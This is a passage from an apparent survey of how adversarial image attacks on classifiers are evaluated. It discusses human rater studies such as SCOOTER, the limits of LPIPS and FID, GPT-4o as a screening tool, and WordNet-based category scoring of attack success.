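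In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight people saw one picture at a time and answered whether it was original or modified. They called 91.5% of clean photographs original, but only 19.0% of the pictures made with the paper's proposed attack. The paper describes the study as small and its result as a rough indication, but such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Study | What people saw | What they decided | Result for the adversarial pictures |
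|---|---|---|---|
| *Generative Adversarial Training* | Generated scenes | Which class it shows | 98.7% to 99.7% correct |
| *Generative Adversarial Training* | Generated scenes | Real or generated | 70.8% to 74.3% called real |
| *SemanticAdv* | Original and altered portrait, 2 seconds | Which looks more reasonable | Chosen in 39% to 45% of trials |
| *Latent Transfer Attack* | One picture | Original or modified | 19.0% called original |
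| *SCOOTER* | One picture | How modified it looks | Average from −1.69 to −0.52 |

The attacks and datasets also differ, so the question wording can't explain all of this variation. Still, the same set of images could have a 99% success rate on the label question and a 19% success rate on the editing question.

SCOOTER's recruitment and instructions primed its raters to be suspicious. The advertisement asked "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and the instructions taught raters to look for odd colours and sharp edges. Someone scrolling past the same images would probably notice less. But the raters were just as suspicious of the real photographs and still usually rated them as real, so suspicion alone doesn't explain the gap between their ratings of real and modified images.

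Ratings also depend on the other pictures in a session. In the AdvPP and ACA experiments, people gave real photographs lower scores than in the other four experiments and spent about 8 seconds on each picture instead of about 6. Apparently, people became less sure of the real photographs when the adversarial pictures were harder to spot. An attack's average score therefore means little without the average for real photographs from the same session.

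### Does the edit have to go unnoticed?

SCOOTER's criterion is stricter than robustness testing requires. A picture with a correct label and a plausible scene can test a classifier even if people can tell that it was edited. A classifier that fails on a black-and-white spaniel has made a real mistake, although SCOOTER's instructions would have people rate that picture as modified. Edits need to go unnoticed mainly when an attacker has to get a picture past a human, such as a moderator.

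This reply justifies using some of the attacks as robustness tests, but not the claims made for them. Jianqi Chen and colleagues call DiffAttack "imperceptible" in their paper's title, and the ratings contradict this, at least for images made against a robust classifier. An ordinary ResNet-50 is easier to fool, so the attacks could probably have fooled it with smaller changes. Fazlija and colleagues chose the robust classifier partly to force larger changes.

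Part of the criticism also holds under the requirement for a plausible scene. SCOOTER drew each rater's real and adversarial pictures independently, so on average only about one of the 50 adversarial pictures had its original in the same session. Raters could therefore seldom mark a picture down for differing from its original, for example by showing winter instead of summer, and usually had to find something suspicious in the picture itself. Smoothed textures and garbled writing don't occur in ordinary photographs, so they matter to a tester who wants natural pictures. ACA's abstract objects are more serious because they also make the label doubtful.

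However, SCOOTER does not control for the effect of the diffusion model itself. ACA and DiffAttack pass the photograph through Stable Diffusion, which can smooth textures and damage text even without an attack. Asking people to rate reconstructions made without an attack would show how much of the gap comes from Stable Diffusion and how much from the adversarial search.

However one answers the reply, the ratings show that fooling a classifier is different from fooling a person. NCF fooled the classifier most often and had the lowest rating, while AdvPP fooled it least often and had the highest. Six attacks are too few to establish a general rule, but they are enough to show that an attack's success rate doesn't measure how its images look.

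### What raters can't judge

If a picture contained an invisible noise pattern, people would still give it the right label and say it looked real and unedited. Ratings therefore can't be used to test the objection by Collins and colleagues that plain adversarial guidance may only hide a faint pattern in a normal picture. Purification and transfer tests are more useful for that.

Raters can confirm that a picture shows a hamster, but they can't tell why the classifier failed, such as whether the background, the pose or a texture misled it. Even after human checking, an attack's success rate doesn't estimate how often the classifier fails in ordinary use.

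For some datasets, most people don't know the correct labels. A crowd worker who rejects the label "Norwich terrier" for a generated image may not know the breed. Mixing in untouched photographs would show how often this happens. X-rays and photographs of diseased leaves need expert raters, who cost more.

### Why automatic scores can't replace raters

LPIPS and FID measure different things from human raters, so they can't replace a SCOOTER study, even though one costs about £215 per attack. LPIPS gives a large distance for a flawless change from summer to winter, but a small one for a small smear across a dog's face. FID scores whole sets of images, so it can't identify which ones no longer match their label.

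Fazlija and colleagues measured the rank correlation between people's ratings of individual pictures and each of 15 measures of similarity to the original, including LPIPS. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The best measure for each attack reached only 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack, 0.17 for cAdv, 0.15 for NCF, 0.14 for ACA and 0.10 for AdvPP. LPIPS was not the best measure for any of the six attacks.

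Noise in the ratings may be part of the problem. The 2,500 ratings of ACA pictures covered 1,099 pictures, about two ratings each, and no measure could predict such unstable averages well. But noise can't explain the result for AdvPP, whose 241 pictures had about ten ratings each and whose best correlation was the lowest of all.

SCOOTER also includes the Fréchet distance, the calculation behind FID, with features from a newer network. It ranked NCF best and AdvPP worst, the reverse of the human ranking. Fazlija and colleagues see this as an alarming failure of the measure, but the distance depends strongly on the number of pictures, and NCF had about 2,700 successful pictures while AdvPP had 241. Apart from cAdv, the six attacks rank in order of how many pictures they produced. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the measure differs from human ratings on the same pictures, though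 it is a good reason not to use the measure to compare attacks with different success rates.

On ImageNet, *AdvDiff* uses another automatic score, recall, to detect changed labels. Recall is the share of real pictures whose features fall within the range of the generated pictures' features. Recall rose from 0.21 to 0.35 when the GAN search attacked with BigGAN, but only from 0.73 to 0.75 under AdvDiff. *AdvDiff* treats the larger rise as a sign of changed labels, but recall can also rise when an attack produces more varied pictures of the correct class.

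GPT-4o did better as a first screen. It rated 95.8% of the real photographs as real and flagged about nine in ten pictures from SemAdv, cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack, for less than $5 per full set. It did much worse on AdvPP, which was also the hardest attack for people to spot, so a picture that GPT-4o rates as real could still look edited to people. Newer models may do better, but they would also need to be compared with human ratings.

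### Scoring by broader category

Some misclassifications are too minor to count for much even when the label survives, such as mistaking a great white shark for a tiger shark. To exclude them, Hu and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, so that "canoe" comes under "boat". They removed categories that were too broad to be useful, took the lowest remaining category on each branch, and dropped any that already lay within another chosen category. If $a$ is the broader category for a picture, the attack succeeds only when

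$$
a\notin\operatorname{Ancestors}\big(f(x_{\text{adv}})\big),
$$

which means that the classifier's answer lies outside the category. Calling a canoe another kind of boat no longer counts, but calling it a bathtub does.

The success rate again counts only the pictures whose unattacked companion the classifier labelled correctly. With ResNet-50 supplying the gradient, the average rates over six classifiers changed as follows:

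| Attack | Any wrong label counts | Only a wrong category counts |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack with momentum | 41.5% | 22.8% |
| SD-NAE | 47.4% | 31.8% |
| VENOM | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| InSUR | 62.0% | 47.9% |

Three of the four attacks lost between 14 and 19 points, while VENOM lost none. The columns don't isolate the effect of the scoring, because the prompts changed too. Scoring one set of pictures both ways would show how many of the errors were near-synonyms.

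The method also detects some label changes without human review. If an attack turns a great white shark into a tiger shark and the classifier correctly predicts "tiger shark", the attack doesn't count as a success because both sharks belong to the same category. But an attack that turns a hamster into a person still counts, since the classifier's answer falls outside the original category, so people have to check the images for changes of this kind.

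A new dataset may not have a suitable hierarchy, and a broad category can hide errors that matter. For the tomato-leaf classifier, if early and late blight were grouped as "blight", confusing the two would not count as an error.
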